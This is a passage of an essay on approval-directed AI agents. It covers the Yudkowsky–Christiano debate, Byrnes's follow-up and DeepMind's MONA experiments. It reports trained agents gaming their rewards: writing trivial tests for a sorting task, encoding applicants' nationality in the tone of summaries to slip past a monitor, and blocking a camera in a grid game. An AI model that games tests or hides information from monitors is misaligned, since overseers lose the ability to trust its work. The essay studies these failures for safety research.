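Yudkowsky's most serious objection, in the Arbital exchange, applies even if the AI's predictions are correct. The AI might find a plan that the operator would approve but that would kill her, because she had missed something. In general, the harder a system searches for options that score well on an imperfect measure, the more likely it is that the top option scores well because of a flaw in the measure. Yudkowsky said that a useful design which could kill people only through a mistaken prediction would already solve the problem of safe AI in principle, but he didn't think Christiano had produced one.

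Christiano replied that he was making a smaller claim, which he described as roughly one step of ten in his research plan. He claimed that if people could build a genie that was safe with a lot of human involvement, they could build one that was safe with very little, as long as it predicted people well enough.

He was less worried about prediction errors. He accepted that an AI would make them, but he thought the dangerous failures were those in which a capable system pursues alien goals, and he didn't see how misunderstanding a person would lead to that. As long as the AI is trying to do what people want, an error about what they want makes it do something slightly wrong for a while, much like any other mistake at work.

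To take an extreme case, he fully expected that a pseudo-genie would not predict him giving instructions that would predictably get him killed, because knowing that he doesn't want to die requires no subtle understanding of human values. He thought it was similarly easy to recognise that he would object to losing control of the machines he had built. He also suggested a classifier that flags any instruction with even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection. He expected it to catch most of the instructions that people would really object to, but said something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past it.

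That condition separates the pseudo-genie from Arthur. The pseudo-genie predicts what the operator would say and does it, so nothing in the extra machinery searches for instructions that score well. Arthur picks whichever of its options has the highest predicted rating, so Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against it. Christiano acknowledged that using approval instead of imitation might raise additional concerns, depending on how designers set it up.

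Mild failures can also be serious for the people they affect. If an AI misjudges how much the oncologist cares about the patient's piano playing, the patient loses the use of her fingers, even though the AI hasn't acquired alien goals and won't take over the hospital. Christiano's argument is much better at ruling out the worst outcomes than at protecting everything the operator values.

Yudkowsky suggested, while admitting this might be unfair, that they disagreed because Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor flaws add up to certain death. He compared building a superhuman AI to building a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy. Christiano agreed that they differed about the chance of disaster, but thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

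In his 2017 essay on corrigibility, Christiano gave a further reason to expect the errors to shrink. An AI doesn't need to know much about people's values to infer that they don't want it to mislead them or stop them from correcting it, so it should be able to learn corrigibility more easily than the rest of what they value. A corrigible AI would help people find and fix its other mistakes, so designers could start from a broad range of systems and still end up with an acceptable one.

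Wei Dai's example of an AI that honestly persuades Christiano of something false is a problem for this argument. People can correct an error only if somebody notices it, and in that example both the AI and Christiano believe the conclusion. Corrigibility might still lead an AI to report that it was about to use stolen bone marrow, but it would help much less with a mistake that had already changed the operator's own standard.

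### The stand-in for the operator

More recent work has concentrated on what would play Hugh's part inside the machine. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training methods Christiano proposed for it. Byrnes doesn't think those methods would work very well, but he thinks the idea may be worth saving.

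He starts from a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with whatever scores its behaviour. An AI that tries to maximise the output of its utility function can edit the function to produce a higher number. Designers can avoid this by having the AI judge every plan with its current function. That function gives a low score to a plan to edit it, because the edit achieves nothing that the function counts as good.

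An approval-directed agent judges plans by what its operator would think of them now. It gives a low score to a plan to brainwash her, since she doesn't want that. An AI that instead tries to maximise the rating she eventually gives can raise that rating by deceiving or brainwashing her.

Byrnes credits Demski with pointing out two problems. The first is that a real person can't judge the plans. They would be in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people may be unable to read, and the AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Byrnes notes that even one human in daily life considers several plans a second. So the AI needs a learned substitute for the operator, and nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgement differs from hers.

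The second problem is that the substitute knows only what the operator knows. Suppose the AI is trying to invent new nanotechnology and is deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The operator doesn't know what that means, so a faithful imitation of her can't judge the plan either. Here Christiano's limit restricts what the AI can think about as well as what it can do.

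One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can follow. The AI must have built its new concept out of others, which may be easier to understand. If the explanation still makes no sense, the simulated human can reject the plan. That seems a reasonable rule when the AI has time to spare, though it would also rule out any correct idea that nobody could explain clearly.

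Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who admires an honest friend, also called Hugh, and takes pride in his own honesty. Alex would love to win Hugh's approval, but not by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. The plan might impress Hugh later, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it now. Byrnes takes this as evidence that using imagined approval as the standard can work in a generally intelligent mind, though he accepts that other motives sometimes outweigh it. Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what was actually good. Byrnes says that his post contains no plan for building safe AI, and that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to one.

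### Training an AI on approval of each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tested a method that resembles Christiano's proposal. *MONA* (2025) cites his approval-directed agents as having a similar aim. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. For example, it might first weaken a test and then pass it.

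Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations, because it strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow. If r is the reward for a step, the agent learns to take the action that maximises

r(now) + the expected sum of r(later)

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

r(now) + approval(now)

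The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help in the future, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to manipulate the approval for the current step, for instance by making a human rater believe that a bad action will turn out well.

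They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much to learn. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent had learned to cheat. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

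In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

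The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the agent with ordinary training scored higher. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality gave both agents' summaries average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. But changing only the nationality on an application made the ordinary agent's decisions much worse, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For one applicant with $355 a year left after expenses, it described the finances favourably when the application listed her as Welsh and warned about the extremely low margin when it listed her as English.

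The third setting was a simulated grid, usually 4×4, with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, at which point a camera would detect it and end the game. But the agent earned a point for each box, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time. MONA never led to it, and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

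These results suggest that the overseer doesn't always need to understand much of what people value. In the loan test, the step-by-step approval covered only whether a summary discussed nationality. In the grid, though, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did exactly what they wanted. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed to look several steps ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, a moderate horizon worked without hacking, but with a longer one the agent hacked again.

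### Approval that depends on results

The overseer can undo the benefit by judging an action by its results. In a variation of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the copy's score as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone nudged the copy towards the right answer, and nationality affected the decisions again.

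Using a better forecaster can have the same effect. If the overseer asked a prediction market how good the decisions based on a summary would be, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it was there. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often predict an action's value without seeing what the agent does next. This makes it harder to give Hugh the benefit of hindsight, which Christiano had suggested as a way around Hugh's limited ability.

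The drawback is that the AI won't learn very good strategies that no overseer would have expected to work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Such a move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. A MONA agent can still do better than copying a human expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it earns at least as much reward as the expert if the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each position.

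In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents still often cheat, including by writing answers to fit the automated tests that check their work. MONA wouldn't necessarily stop that, since an agent can do it in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

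Prescribing a drug that numbs a pianist's fingers can be a single step too. If the oncologist would approve of it because she hasn't thought about the piano, MONA trains the AI to prescribe it.

A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested what happens when a learned model supplies the approval, which is the first problem Byrnes describes. Heath trained one model to predict whether an agent in the grid was heading for the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was heading for the hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most of its failures came from not having learned the task. An agent that can hardly push one box into a hole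 is unlikely to have learned the hack, which requires blocking the camera and pushing in two, so the experiment can't show whether the learned approval would still prevent hacking with full training.
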